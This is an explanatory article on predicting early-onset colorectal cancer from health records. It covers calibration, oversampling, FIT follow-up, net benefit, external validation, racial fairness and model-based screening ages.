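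Among 100,000 people, 20 cancers a year add up to 100 over five years. If the model still detected 73% of them, the PPV would be 0.8%. It is unlikely to detect that many, because Lau and colleagues used data from the last six months before diagnosis. Even a one-year window may overstate the PPV. If the model detects only cancers that doctors will diagnose within six months, there are 10 to find, and the PPV is 0.08%.

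Models with a longer prediction window are more relevant to setting a screening age. With a three-year window, the best model for colon cancer in Sun and colleagues' Florida study had an AUC of 0.689. If the scores of cases and controls form bell curves of equal width, that AUC corresponds to a sensitivity of about 26% at a specificity of 91%. A flag would then multiply the odds of cancer by 2.9, compared with 8.1 for the GPT-4o model. A flagged person whose risk had been 20 per 100,000 a year would have a risk of about 58 per 100,000, or one in 1,700.

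That is still a very small risk, but it is slightly higher than the average at ages 45 to 49, when US guidelines already recommend screening. At ages 30 to 34, people with the same flag would have a risk of about 19 per 100,000, well below that average. So a low PPV does not by itself rule out earlier screening, though it does mean that it would be wrong to tell flagged people they probably have cancer.

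### Correcting a score from a case-control study

A similar adjustment can turn an individual score into a risk. It is easiest in odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient with a given record has cancer are

odds of cancer given the record = likelihood ratio × odds of cancer before seeing the record

The likelihood ratio is how much more common that record is among people with cancer than among people without it. If researchers sample cases and controls at random from those two groups, the likelihood ratio is the same in the sample as in the population. Only the starting odds differ:

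model odds = likelihood ratio × sample odds

true odds = likelihood ratio × population odds

Dividing the second equation by the first gives the correction:

**true odds = model odds × (population odds ÷ sample odds)**

With five controls per case, the sample odds are 1/5, or 0.2. At 20 cancers per 100,000 people, the population odds are 20/99,980, or about 0.0002. Dividing the population odds by the sample odds gives a correction factor of about 0.001. A score of 50% means odds of 1, which the correction reduces to about 0.001, a risk of about 0.1%.

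| Score in a one-to-five sample | Corrected yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 17% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 0.10% |
| 90% | 0.9% |
| 97% | 3.1% |

In a logistic regression, the correction subtracts 6.9 from the constant b₀, because the natural logarithm of 0.001 is −6.9. The other weights and the ranking of patients stay the same.

The correction works only if the scores were accurate in the sample and the controls represent everyone without the disease. Sun and colleagues left out people who rarely see a doctor, so their controls were not representative.

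The simple correction can't give individual risks when cases and controls are matched on age and sex. With five controls of the same age for every case, the odds of being a case in the sample are 1/5 at every age, but in the population the disease is nearly 12 times as common at 40 to 44 as at 20 to 24. A single correction factor would give everyone with a score of 50% the same risk of 0.1%. With age-specific incidence, that score corresponds to a risk of about 0.01% at ages 20 to 24, 0.03% at 30 to 34 and 0.11% at 40 to 44.

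Developers could instead calculate a separate factor for each combination of age and sex. They would need the incidence in each group and would have to assume that, for example, anaemia multiplies the odds of cancer by the same amount in a woman of 25 as in a man of 44. Sun and colleagues' models would be harder to correct because their propensity-score matching also used race and ethnicity and did not guarantee five controls per case within each group.

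### How to measure calibration

Checking whether corrected risks are right requires comparing them with patients' actual outcomes. A model is well calibrated if, among people given a risk of 0.1%, about one in 1,000 develops the disease over the stated period. The AUC does not measure calibration because it depends only on how the model ranks people, and multiplying everyone's odds by 1,000 leaves that ranking unchanged.

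*Calibration-in-the-large* is agreement between the average predicted risk and the overall rate of disease. Statisticians often measure it with the calibration intercept, which van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, define as the value of a that best fits the outcomes in

log-odds of disease = a + predicted log-odds

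The ideal value of a is 0. A negative value means the predictions are too high on average. If a clinic used uncorrected scores from the one-to-five sample above, a would be about −6.9.

The *calibration slope* shows whether the differences between patients are the right size. It is the value of b in

log-odds of disease = a′ + b × predicted log-odds

The ideal calibration slope is 1. A slope below 1 means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low, usually because the model overfitted its training data. With a slope of 0.5, two patients whose predicted odds differ by a factor of four have actual odds that differ by a factor of two.

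A *calibration plot* shows predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis, for groups of patients or as a smooth curve. Perfect predictions lie on the diagonal. The plot can reveal errors that the other two measures miss, such as predictions that are accurate for most people but far too high in the top 1%, where decisions about early screening would be made.

All of this is hard when the disease is rare. If researchers follow 100,000 people for a year and divide them into ten groups by predicted risk, the ten points on the plot will be based on a total of about 20 cancers, and some groups may have none.

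### How oversampling inflates risks

Some developers deliberately raise the proportion of cancer cases in the data used to train a model. Hussan and colleagues did this by adding artificial cases with SMOTE, and Sun and colleagues suggest doing it in future work to detect more cases. The resulting risk predictions are likely to be much too high.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured the effect by simulating 24 situations 2,000 times each. They trained logistic regressions on the original data and on data balanced with SMOTE, by duplicating cases, or by discarding non-cases. When 1% of people had the outcome, all three balancing methods gave a median calibration intercept of −4.5 or lower. An intercept of −4.5 means the predicted odds are about 90 times too high, so a person with a true risk of 1% would get a prediction of about 48%. Balancing did not make the models better at ranking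 people by risk.

The same researchers also tested balancing on real data from 3,369 premenopausal women with tumours in or near the ovary, 20% of which were malignant. With a cutoff of 50%, a model trained on the original data found only 31% of the malignant tumours. Balancing the data raised this share to around 70%, but so did lowering the original model's cutoff to 19%, which left the predicted risks unchanged.

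Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Tipping the Balance*, where they retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. SMOTE lowered the AUC by about 0.01, and balancing generally worsened calibration. None of the ten tasks involved cancer, and the rarest outcome occurred in nearly 2% of observations, roughly 90 times the yearly rate of colorectal cancer in the example above. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a review from November 2026, describes similar results from 1,566 prediction models that used other balancing methods on four health databases. It also found that none of the 71 empirical studies it examined reported a calibration measure.

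Liu (2026) views SMOTE more favourably. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, which used five public datasets, Liu found that SMOTE did little damage to the calibration of random forests and gradient boosting, and usually improved ranking enough to compensate. Discarding non-cases damaged calibration far more. In the most unbalanced dataset, with 70 non-cases per case, it raised the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 0.8 to 39.5 percentage points.

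The type of model may explain part of the disagreement. In Andersen and colleagues' data on undiagnosed diabetes, SMOTE made the odds predicted by XGBoost about six times too high, while duplicating cases made them 26 times too high. In their logistic regression for coronary artery disease, both methods made the odds about eight times too high. SMOTE therefore seems to distort some tree-based models less than it distorts logistic regression. But Andersen and colleagues' results, which come from clinical data and include several tree-based models, don't support Liu's claim about better ranking.

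Liu also found that the correction for sampling works after non-cases have been discarded at random but not after SMOTE. This is because the derivation above requires the records of cases in the sample to resemble those of cases in the population, and SMOTE adds artificial cases that may not.

### Recalibration and the data it needs

The simplest form of recalibration estimates a new intercept from observed outcomes and adds it to everyone's log-odds, which leaves the ranking unchanged. A second form, often called Platt scaling, also estimates a slope. Isotonic regression is more flexible but needs more data. It converts scores to probabilities in steps that never go down as the score goes up.

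In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations, a new intercept reduced the median error in the average risk almost to zero but could not correct the slopes, which were too low after SMOTE. Liu found that a single round of Platt scaling or isotonic regression corrected the miscalibration, but in some simulations described in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, recalibration did not fully correct it. Andersen and colleagues recommend training on the original data where possible and changing the cutoff to get the desired sensitivity. SMOTE followed by recalibration is worthwhile only if SMOTE improves the ranking, and there is little sign of that in the clinical data.

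A 2026 study of delays in reaching hospital after a stroke, *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay*, gives an example. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. At a second hospital, a logistic regression trained with SMOTE scored 0.180. Recalibrating it with that hospital's outcomes reduced the score to 0.123, almost the same as the 0.122 of a model trained without SMOTE. Because the recalibration used those outcomes, the recalibrated model still needs testing in a third group of patients.

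To recalibrate a model for early-onset cancer, researchers would need a group of people similar to the patients clinics will use it on, scored on a fixed date and followed for the whole prediction period. A case-control sample is not enough by itself because it does not reflect the true base rate. National statistics could supply the average risk, but checking the calibration slope requires individual scores and outcomes.

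Checking a model's calibration requires a large number of people. At 20 cancers per 100,000 people a year, a group of 500,000 would produce about 100 cancers in one year. With only 25 cancers, the overall rate would be uncertain by about 40% in either direction, and estimates for the highest-risk people or for groups such as men and women would be even less certain.

### Adding FIT as a second step

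Instead of sending all 9,013 flagged people for a colonoscopy, a clinic could first offer them FIT, the stool test for hidden blood. In studies of older adults, FIT detects about 74% of colorectal cancers and has a specificity of about 95%. Suppose those figures hold in flagged young adults and everyone completes the test:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 14.6 | 8,998 | 9,013 |
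| Flagged, then positive on FIT | 10.8 | 450 | 461 |

The PPV rises from 0.16% to 2.3%, or one in 43. Overall sensitivity falls to 54% (0.73 × 0.74), so the two steps together miss about nine of the 20 cancers. If FIT detected 67% of cancers instead of 74%, overall sensitivity would be 49% and the PPV 2.1%.

At ages 30 to 34, the PPV after both steps would be 0.8%. At 40 to 44 it would be 2.6%.

FIT contributes more to this result than the model does. Offering FIT to all 100,000 people, without a model, would find 14.8 cancers with about 5,000 false alarms. The model alone finds slightly fewer cancers, with nearly twice as many false alarms. Using the model to choose who gets FIT would cut stool tests from 100,000 to about 9,000 and colonoscopies from about 5,000 to 461, but would miss four more cancers than offering FIT to everyone.

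The calculation assumes that being flagged by the model doesn't change the chance of a positive FIT, either among people with cancer or among people without it. This is probably wrong for a model that relies on bleeding and anaemia. Such a model would tend to flag bleeding tumours, which FIT is good at detecting, so the overall sensitivity could be higher than 54%, though never above the model's own 73%. It would also tend to flag people who bleed from haemorrhoids. If 10% of the flagged people without cancer had a positive FIT instead of 5%, there would be 900 false alarms and the PPV would fall to 1.2%. Only a study that gives FIT to flagged young adults can show which effect is larger.

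People also have to complete both steps. If only about half of those with a positive FIT went on to have a colonoscopy, as in the figures that Robert Smith presented, only about five of the 10.8 cancers would be found in time.

### The 3% threshold for symptoms

English guidance on suspected cancer generally advises urgent investigation when a patient's symptoms carry a risk of at least 3%. The risk for a patient flagged by the model is far lower, at 0.16%. The base rate would have to be about 380 per 100,000 a year for a flag alone to indicate a 3% risk, which is higher than the US rate even at ages 85 and over (229). If the patient also has a positive FIT, the risk in the main example is 2.3%, which is close to the threshold, and a base rate of about 26 per 100,000 would raise it to 3%.

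The English 3% threshold applies to people with symptoms who may already have cancer, not to screening, which guidelines recommend to people at much lower risk. A flag that indicates a risk far below 3% may therefore still be relevant to screening, but it does not justify the urgency with which doctors treat suspected cancer. A low score should not delay investigation of rectal bleeding or unexplained anaemia.

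### Net benefit

A threshold such as 3% implies a judgement about how many unnecessary investigations are acceptable for each cancer found. Net benefit uses that judgement to put true and false positives on one scale:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ N) − (false positives ÷ N) × t/(1 − t)

N is the number of people and t is the threshold risk at which an investigation becomes worthwhile. If t is 10%, then t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive. At 3% it takes about 32, and at 1% it takes 99.

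For the model followed by FIT, with t at 1%, the net benefit per 100,000 people is 10.8 − 450/99, or about 6.3. This is as good as finding 6.3 cancers with no false alarms at all. The table compares it with other ways to choose who has a colonoscopy, assuming that colonoscopy finds every cancer:

| Who has a colonoscopy | Cancers found | False alarms | Net benefit per 100,000, t = 1% | Net benefit per 100,000, t = 3% |
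|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone flagged by the model | 14.6 | 8,998 | −76 | −264 |
| Everyone with a positive FIT | 14.8 | 4,999 | −36 | −140 |
| Those flagged who then have a positive FIT | 10.8 | 450 | +6.3 | −3.1 |
| Everyone | 20 | 99,980 | −990 | −3,072 |

A rule for choosing patients has a positive net benefit only when its PPV is higher than the threshold t. At a threshold of 1%, the combination of model and FIT is the only option better than doing nothing. At 3%, even the combination is slightly worse. Sending everyone the model flags straight to colonoscopy would be worthwhile only if finding one cancer justified about 600 unnecessary colonoscopies.

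A poorly calibrated model that overestimates risk can do more harm than good, because it puts too many people over the threshold. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' ovarian tumour data, models trained on balanced data ranked patients about as well as models trained on the original data, but had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 30% or more.

The table leaves out the benefit of finding high-risk polyps, which some of the 450 people with false alarms would have and which a doctor could remove. It also leaves out the burden of about 9,000 stool tests, and it counts every cancer found equally, even one that would have been diagnosed two weeks later anyway.

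## Do the models hold up in other hospitals, later years and different groups of patients?

The risk calculated for a flagged patient is right only if the model performs as well in the clinic as it did in the study. Researchers can check this on new patients from the same hospitals, patients from later years, or patients from other hospitals.

### Internal, temporal and external validation

Internal validation tests a model on patients from the same source as its training data. Researchers can set some patients aside for testing, as Hussan and colleagues did with 30% of their Ohio State participants. They can also use cross-validation, in which they divide the patients into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. Both methods can reveal overfitting, but they can't reveal that a model depends on one hospital's practices, because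 those practices affect both the training and test data.

In temporal validation, researchers train a model on earlier patients and test it on later ones. In external validation, they test it on patients from places that did not supply its training data. A hospital considering a model from elsewhere needs external validation most.

The studies that introduced the Ohio State models, Cleveland Clinic's score, the Colon Age tool for veterans and Truveta's fine-tuned GPT-4o validated them only internally. Sun and colleagues also split their data at the start of 2015 for a temporal test, which lowered the AUC by about 0.02. US hospitals replaced the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases with the tenth in October 2015, which made the test harder because the training records used the old codes and most of the test records used the new ones. Merging the codes into broader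 Phecodes probably reduced the effect of this change. Because the test stayed within one network, the small drop is weak evidence of how the model would perform at a hospital in another state.

### Two English models tested elsewhere

The best evidence on how colorectal models perform in new settings comes from England, though those models cover a much wider age range. COLOFIT, which was developed with data from Nottingham, uses FIT result, age, sex and two blood measurements to estimate the risk of cancer in patients with symptoms. Tamm, Shine and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of the COLOFIT colorectal cancer risk prediction model*, tested it on 51,477 patients in Oxford, of whom 659 had cancer.

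The calibration slope was 1.05, close to the ideal of 1, but there were 52% more cancers than the model predicted. In the best of six time periods, the excess was 9%.

COLOFIT is meant to reduce the number of people sent for urgent investigation, compared with using FIT alone, without missing more cancers. In Oxford it would have cut referrals by 8% overall, but the effect varied by period, from a 23% cut to a 2% increase. The model's formula stayed the same throughout, but family doctors had started using FIT for patients with rectal bleeding as well as for those with milder symptoms, and the hospital had replaced plain stool pots with devices that keep samples from degrading. In Oxford 12.0% of patients had a positive FIT, compared with 22.4% in Nottingham. Tamm and colleagues advise adopting COLOFIT only where at least 17% of tests are positive and between 1.3% and 1.6% of the patients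 tested have cancer.

Even this large study has little to offer on young adults. Only 18 of the 5,917 patients under 40 had cancer.

The other model, BLOODTRACC, held up better. It uses age and trends in three blood measurements to predict colorectal cancer two years ahead. Virdee, Birks and colleagues (2026), in *Full BLOOD count TRends for colorectal cAnCer deteCtion (BLOODTRACC)*, tested it on 6.5 million people aged 40 and over, whose family doctors used different record software from the doctors in the original study. The AUC fell by only about 0.02, to 0.73 in men and 0.74 in women, and the calibration slopes were 0.92 and 0.95. However, age accounts for much of that performance. Among people of similar age, the AUC was 0.54 to 0.63 in men and 0.58 to 0.63 in women.

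BLOODTRACC may hold up well in other settings because it uses few inputs, and they mean much the same everywhere. A haemoglobin test measures the same substance in any laboratory, while different people may use a code like "other symptoms involving the abdomen" differently.

### Why performance moves

Coding habits change over time as well as between hospitals. In the London records that Raviez and colleagues used, recorded events rose from about 5 million a year in the 1990s to about 130 million a year in the 2020s, and the number of different codes in use grew about two and a half times. Three recorded visits in a year could therefore be a sign of poor health in 1995 but be normal in 2025. The researchers left calendar dates out of their model to keep it from basing predictions on the era.

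Patterns of testing affect how well models hold up because many models use the fact that a doctor ordered a test, whatever the result. If a hospital starts giving everyone an annual blood count, having one no longer suggests that a doctor was worried. Cui and Finkelstein's model relied partly on telehealth visits, which were rare before the Covid-19 pandemic.

Some hospitals don't record everything a model needs. *Clinical Prediction Models Incorporating Blood Test Trend for Cancer Detection*, a 2025 review, found ten external validation studies of ColonFlag, a model based on blood counts. In one study, British records lacked one of the blood measurements, so the researchers removed it from the model. The review describes that validation as incomplete because the researchers had tested a different model. Hussan and colleagues' models would have the same problem outside the United States because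 they use average incomes from US tax returns.

Hospitals also differ in the kinds of patients they see. A university hospital may see many patients referred by other doctors, while a community clinic sees mostly people with minor complaints. Cancer is more common among the hospital's patients, so a model calibrated on them will overestimate risk at the clinic. Differences in the amount of data can matter too. Park and colleagues found that their pretrained models did better across 26 cancers on records from Columbia University's medical centre than on those from All of Us, a national research programme. Columbia had about three times as many patients, although the records in All of Us were about three times as long.

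A harder problem is that studies can miss cases when a patient's care is split between health systems. Suppose a 40-year-old's family doctor records anaemia in one system, and a hospital in another diagnoses the cancer. Researchers using the first system's data would count the patient as having anaemia but no cancer. Researchers using the second system's data would see the cancer but no earlier history, and would exclude the patient if they followed Sun and colleagues' rule requiring at least two years of records.

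When Virdee and colleagues added diagnoses from hospital, family doctor and death records to those from England's national cancer registry, the number of cancers rose by 7% in men and 8% in women, and the model's underestimate of risk got worse. A US hospital that relies on its own codes, without a registry, probably misses a larger share of cancers than the English registry did.

### How a lower screening age changes the training data

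A change in screening policy can abruptly change recorded diagnoses, even if the disease itself changes slowly. The American Cancer Society's *Two New ACS Studies Report Surge in Colorectal Cancer Screening* (2025) reports such a change after the US starting age for screening fell from 50 to 45. Diagnoses among people aged 45 to 49 rose by 1.1% a year from 2004 to 2019, then by 12% a year from 2019 to 2022. Most of the acceleration was in cancers that had not spread, which rose from 11.7 to 17.5 per 100,000 between 2021 and 2022.

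The researchers attribute this jump mainly to first-time screening, and trends in neighbouring age groups support that explanation. Diagnoses rose steadily by 1.6% a year at ages 20 to 39 and by 2.0% to 2.6% a year at ages 40 to 44, with no comparable jump. Screening therefore probably explains most of the recent acceleration in early-onset disease that *Temporal Trends in Six Major Cancers* reports. It does not explain the longer rise, because advanced cancers are also increasing in adults under 45.

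A model that was perfectly calibrated for people aged 45 to 49 in 2019 would have predicted too few diagnoses by 2022. Diagnoses in this age group rose 12% a year, or about 40% over the three years, so there would have been about 1.4 for every one predicted.

Recalibration could correct the average predicted risk, but screening would still change who counts as a case and what the model learns from their records. For example, a woman might have a slow-growing tumour that causes no symptoms at 47. Without screening, she might develop anaemia and be diagnosed at 49, so the training data would contain a case with anaemia. With screening, she would be diagnosed at 47 with no warning signs in her record. If a doctor had found and removed the growth a few years earlier, while it was still a polyp, she would count as a person without cancer.

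Screening at ages 45 to 49 rose by 62% between 2019 and 2023, but not among people without insurance or those who had not finished high school. The additional early diagnoses therefore came mostly from people with better access to care. A model trained on data from these years could learn that signs of regular care, such as vaccinations and routine blood tests, predict cancer.

Models for people under 45, such as Sun and colleagues', largely avoid this effect for now, but it would appear if clinics began screening the people these models flag. Flagged patients would then have more cancers found early and more polyps removed than other patients, so later records would no longer show what would have happened to them without the model.

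### How a model can fail some groups

A model can perform well on average but poorly for part of the population. This can happen in several ways, which need different remedies.

People with little access to care have less information in their health records. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a 2026 review, describes a model for childhood asthma whose error rate was 35% higher for the poorest quarter of children than for better-off ones. Relevant records were missing for 41% of the poorer children and 24% of the others. In the data for a colorectal cancer model, more of the poorer patients' symptoms would be marked as absent because the patients never had the chance to report them.

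Recorded information can also be less reliable for some groups of patients. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied 77,836 Black and White adults aged 40 to 74 in the south-eastern United States. Black participants were less likely than White participants to have a known family history of colorectal cancer (5.9% against 8.4%), although they were more likely to develop the disease. They were also more likely not to know their family history. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer over 10 years by 74% among White participants but made no difference among Black participants, probably in part because many people with affected relatives had no recorded family history.

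Missed diagnoses introduce errors into the outcome that the model is trained to predict. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients and people on low incomes are more likely to have early-onset colorectal cancer diagnosed late, according to Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) in *Ablation Study of a Fairness Auditing Agentic System for Bias Mitigation*. Suppose 20 people per 100,000 develop cancer in each of two groups, but doctors diagnose only 15 of the 20 in one group during the study. A model could underestimate that group's risk by a quarter and still appear well calibrated when validated against the same records.

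Late diagnosis can make a model look better. If researchers remove the year of records before diagnosis, a patient diagnosed 18 months after symptoms began still has six months of symptoms in the record, while a patient diagnosed after two months has none. Cancer may therefore be easier to detect in the group that receives slower care.

The best-known case of a biased outcome measure comes from outside cancer. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) audited an algorithm that selected patients for extra care and, according to Ionescu and colleagues, found that it systematically under-referred Black patients. The algorithm used health care costs as a stand-in for medical need. Spending depends on how much care people get as well as how ill they are, so a group with poorer access looks healthier than it is. A recorded cancer diagnosis is a much better outcome to predict than cost, but it also depends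 on the patient reaching a doctor who investigates.

Colorectal cancer is more common in some groups than in others, and more than twice as common in Alaska Native people as in White Americans. Even with perfect records, a model that includes nothing related to this difference will underestimate risk in Alaska Native people or overestimate it in White Americans.

Finally, a predictor can be a proxy for something else. Average income in the patient's postcode was among the strongest predictors in Hussan and colleagues' best model for cancer or high-risk polyps. It may reflect diet, smoking, race, insurance or access to colonoscopy. If it reflects access, the model partly predicts which patients reach Ohio State's endoscopy unit, and the pattern may be different or reversed in another city. A model that excludes race would still have some information about race from patients' postcodes.

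### What matching on race leaves out

Sun and colleagues matched cases and controls on race, ethnicity and sex, among other things. Non-Hispanic Black patients made up 26% of the colon cancer cases and 27% of the controls. Matching keeps the model from using race as a shortcut, but it also hides any real difference in risk between racial groups.

An Alaska Native patient and a White patient with the same record would get about the same score. With five controls per case, a score of 50% would correspond to a yearly risk of about 0.40% for the Alaska Native patient and 0.18% for the White patient. These figures are a rough illustration based on incidence at all ages. As with age, developers would have to use population statistics to add the difference back.

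Matching does not make a model equally accurate in each group either. Anaemia might be a strong warning sign in one group and a weak one in another, and a model fitted to everyone would give it an intermediate weight. *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* gives some support for this concern. It built separate models for White and Black Americans, which shared only two predictors, age and years of smoking. Family history appeared only in the model for White patients, as Zink and colleagues' results would suggest. But automatic selection of predictors is unstable in small samples, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

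### Too few patients to tell

Sun and colleagues did not report results by race, and their test sets were too small to give precise ones. The study had 353 non-Hispanic Black and 338 Hispanic patients with colon cancer, so a 20% test set would contain about 70 of each. The table shows estimates, from a standard formula, of how uncertain each group's AUC would be if the best model did equally well in every group. The estimates for the five-year window are also based on the assumption that the share of Black patients stayed the same.

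| Group in the colon cancer test set | Prediction window | Cases | Controls | AUC | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic Black | 1 year | 71 | 371 | 0.748 | 0.68–0.82 |
| Hispanic | 1 year | 68 | 305 | 0.748 | 0.68–0.82 |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 5 years | 28 | 140 | 0.686 | 0.57–0.80 |
| "Other" | 1 year | 3 | 13 | 0.748 | 0.40–1.00 |

With a one-year window, the AUCs for Black and White patients would have to differ by about 0.09 for the difference to be statistically significant. That is more than the model's AUC fell when the researchers lengthened the window from one year to three. The "other" category has only 14 colon cancer cases in the whole study, so the test set provides almost no information about how well the model works for those patients.

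Calibration would be just as uncertain. In a cohort with 71 cancers, an average predicted risk that was exactly right could still appear about 20% too high or 25% too low by chance. The calibration slope is even harder to estimate.

Researchers can get more precise estimates from the same data with cross-validation, which uses every patient for testing once. Using all 353 Black patients with colon cancer would narrow the one-year interval to about 0.72–0.78. For rarer groups, only pooling data from several health systems would help.

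### Measured differences between groups

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, used cross-validation in this way. They studied 4,230 Kaiser Permanente patients in Southern California who had had surgery for colorectal cancer, and predicted whether the cancer would return within three years. The patients' average age was 65, and predicting recurrence is different from predicting a first cancer, but few studies report results by group in such detail.

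They compared a model without race and ethnicity with one that included them, treating a predicted risk of 5% or more as high:

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer returned within three years | 9.5% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Recurrences missed, model without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Recurrences missed, model with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
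| False-positive rate, model without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False-positive rate, model with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |

The model that left out race missed nearly four times as large a share of recurrences in Hispanic patients as in White patients. This is based on only about 15 missed recurrences in Hispanic patients and 7 in White patients, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly. The model also had a calibration slope of 1.51 in Black patients, so it underestimated risk for those at highest risk. The slope's 95% confidence interval was 1.08 to 1.93, based on about 76 recurrences, which gives an idea of how precisely Sun and colleagues could estimate a slope from their data.

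Adding race lowered the slope for Black patients to 1.09 and made the AUCs more similar across groups. It also widened the gap in false-positive rates from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. Separate models for each group did worse than the single model that included race, probably because each was trained on too few patients.

In Khor and colleagues' study, treating every Hispanic patient as high risk had a higher net benefit at the 5% threshold than using any of their four models. A model that is useful on average can therefore be worse than no model for one group.

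Audits of other models have found smaller gaps. *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, a 2025 study based on health records, reports an AUC of 0.82 in Black patients and 0.85 in White patients. Its researchers suggest the model learned more about White patients because there were more of them. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes four models that predicted readmission after colorectal cancer surgery in 112,077 patients. Their error rates differed by race, but they passed a common fairness test comparing Black with White patients.

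The direction of the errors also varies. In Virdee and colleagues' English data, the model underestimated risk in White people, people aged 70 and over, and people with higher deprivation scores.

Ionescu and colleagues studied early-onset disease specifically, testing whether language models could recommend suitable fairness checks. They scored the answers by how closely they resembled a text written by experts. Access to research papers improved the answers about which groups have worse outcomes. The study did not measure whether any cancer prediction model performs fairly across those groups.

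### Should race be a predictor?

The main argument for including race is that it makes predictions more accurate. Zink and colleagues compared two versions of a model that predicts 10-year colorectal cancer risk, one without race and one that included race and let family history have a different weight in Black and White participants. The version without race underestimated risk in Black participants and overestimated it in White participants. Including race mostly improved calibration, and the model ranked people only slightly better, with an overall AUC of 0.613 instead of 0.606. Black participants made up 74.4% of the higher-risk half when race was included, up from 66.1%, so a screening programme based on the scores would have reached more Black patients.

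Opponents of using race in prediction models argue that it is a social category and a poor substitute for the causes of disease. Using it can encourage doctors to treat social inequalities as biological facts, and means that two people with otherwise identical records may get different care. Broad racial categories also hide large differences within each group. As an example of harm, Ionescu and colleagues cite calculators that used race to predict whether a woman could give birth vaginally after a caesarean. These underestimated the chance of success for Black and Hispanic women, and often steered them towards unnecessary surgery.

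Both sides can be right, because the effect of including race depends on how accurately the outcome data record each group's cancers. Including race directs more screening to a group whose recorded incidence is high because the disease is common. But if a group's recorded incidence is low because doctors miss its cancers, including race lowers its scores and makes the underdiagnosis worse. Zink and colleagues accept that adjusting for race may not help when the recorded outcome is biased. Their outcome data came from cancer registries, death records and follow-up surveys, which should miss fewer cancers than one hospital's diagnosis codes.

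The best solution is to measure what race stands in for, such as a complete family history or access to care. Khor and colleagues note that researchers have replaced race in some clinical formulas without losing accuracy in any group. Until that is possible for early-onset cancer, developers should build the model with and without race and compare the results in each group using outcomes from a cancer registry, because leaving race out does not by itself make a model fair.

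### Equal sensitivity or equal calibration

Fairness has several definitions, and a model usually cannot satisfy all of them when the disease is more common in one group than in another. Suppose a model sorts people into just two levels of risk, and its predictions are exactly right in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Cancers in a year | 19 | 37 |
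| People flagged | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Cancers among those flagged | 10 | 30 |
| Risk if flagged | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cancers among those not flagged | 9 | 7 |
| Risk if not flagged | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Sensitivity | 53% | 81% |

A flag indicates the same cancer risk in both groups, so calibration is equal. But the model misses nearly half of the cancers in Group A and only a fifth of those in Group B. A larger share of Group A is at low risk, so a larger share of its cancers occurs in low-risk people.

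To raise sensitivity in Group A to 81%, the clinic would have to flag about 54,000 more people in Group A, each with a risk of 1 in 10,000. The average risk of a flagged person in Group A would fall to about 1 in 4,200. Meanwhile, the clinic would not offer screening to 70,000 people in Group B with the same 1 in 10,000 risk. To lower Group B's sensitivity to match Group A's instead, the clinic would have to withdraw the offer from about 10,500 people in Group B who have a risk of 1 in 1,000.

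Khor and colleagues similarly found that including race improved calibration but widened the gap in false-positive rates between groups. Ionescu and colleagues recommend comparing sensitivity across groups, because the known harm in early-onset disease is missed and delayed diagnosis. For deciding when a person should start screening, calibration seems the better primary test, because it lets a clinic offer the same screening to people with the same risk, whatever their group. A large gap in sensitivity would still be worth investigating, since it could mean that one group's records lack information the model needs.

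Calibration and sensitivity count only diagnosed cancers. If doctors miss a quarter of the cancers in one group, those patients count as healthy in the calibration plot and are left out of the sensitivity calculation.

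## Would screening ages set by a model do better than one age for everyone?

A screening age of 45 applies to everyone, although some 42-year-olds have a higher risk of colorectal cancer than some 47-year-olds. A well-calibrated model could help a health system tell them apart. The health system would then have to decide whether to invite some people earlier, let others wait, or do both.

### Three policies and their harms

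A health system could keep 45 as the standard age and invite younger people with high scores. It could instead let people with low scores wait until after 45. Or it could abolish the standard age and invite anyone whose calculated risk is above a threshold.

The table compares these policies for 100,000 people aged 40 to 44 and 100,000 aged 45 to 49. At US rates for 2022, the younger group would have 22.6 colorectal cancers a year and the older group 48.0. The calculation assumes a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.689 among people of the same age. Sun and colleagues' best model achieved that AUC for colon cancer with a three-year prediction window. The threshold is a yearly risk of 26 per 100,000, because at that threshold a rule based only on risk invites as many people as the age rule.

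| Policy | People invited | Cancers a year among people invited | Cancers a year among people not invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone from 45 | 100,000 | 48.0 | 22.6 |
| Everyone from 45, and high scores from 40 | 129,500 | 60.7 | 9.9 |
| From 45, but low scores wait until 50 | 70,500 | 42.8 | 27.8 |
| Anyone above the risk threshold | 100,000 | 55.6 | 15.1 |
| Everyone from 40 | 200,000 | 70.7 | 0 |

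If people with high scores were invited early, screening could find up to 12.7 more cancers a year. It would also mean testing 29,500 more people, almost none of whom would have developed cancer that year. The typical harm is a needless colonoscopy, or the removal of a polyp that would never have become cancer.

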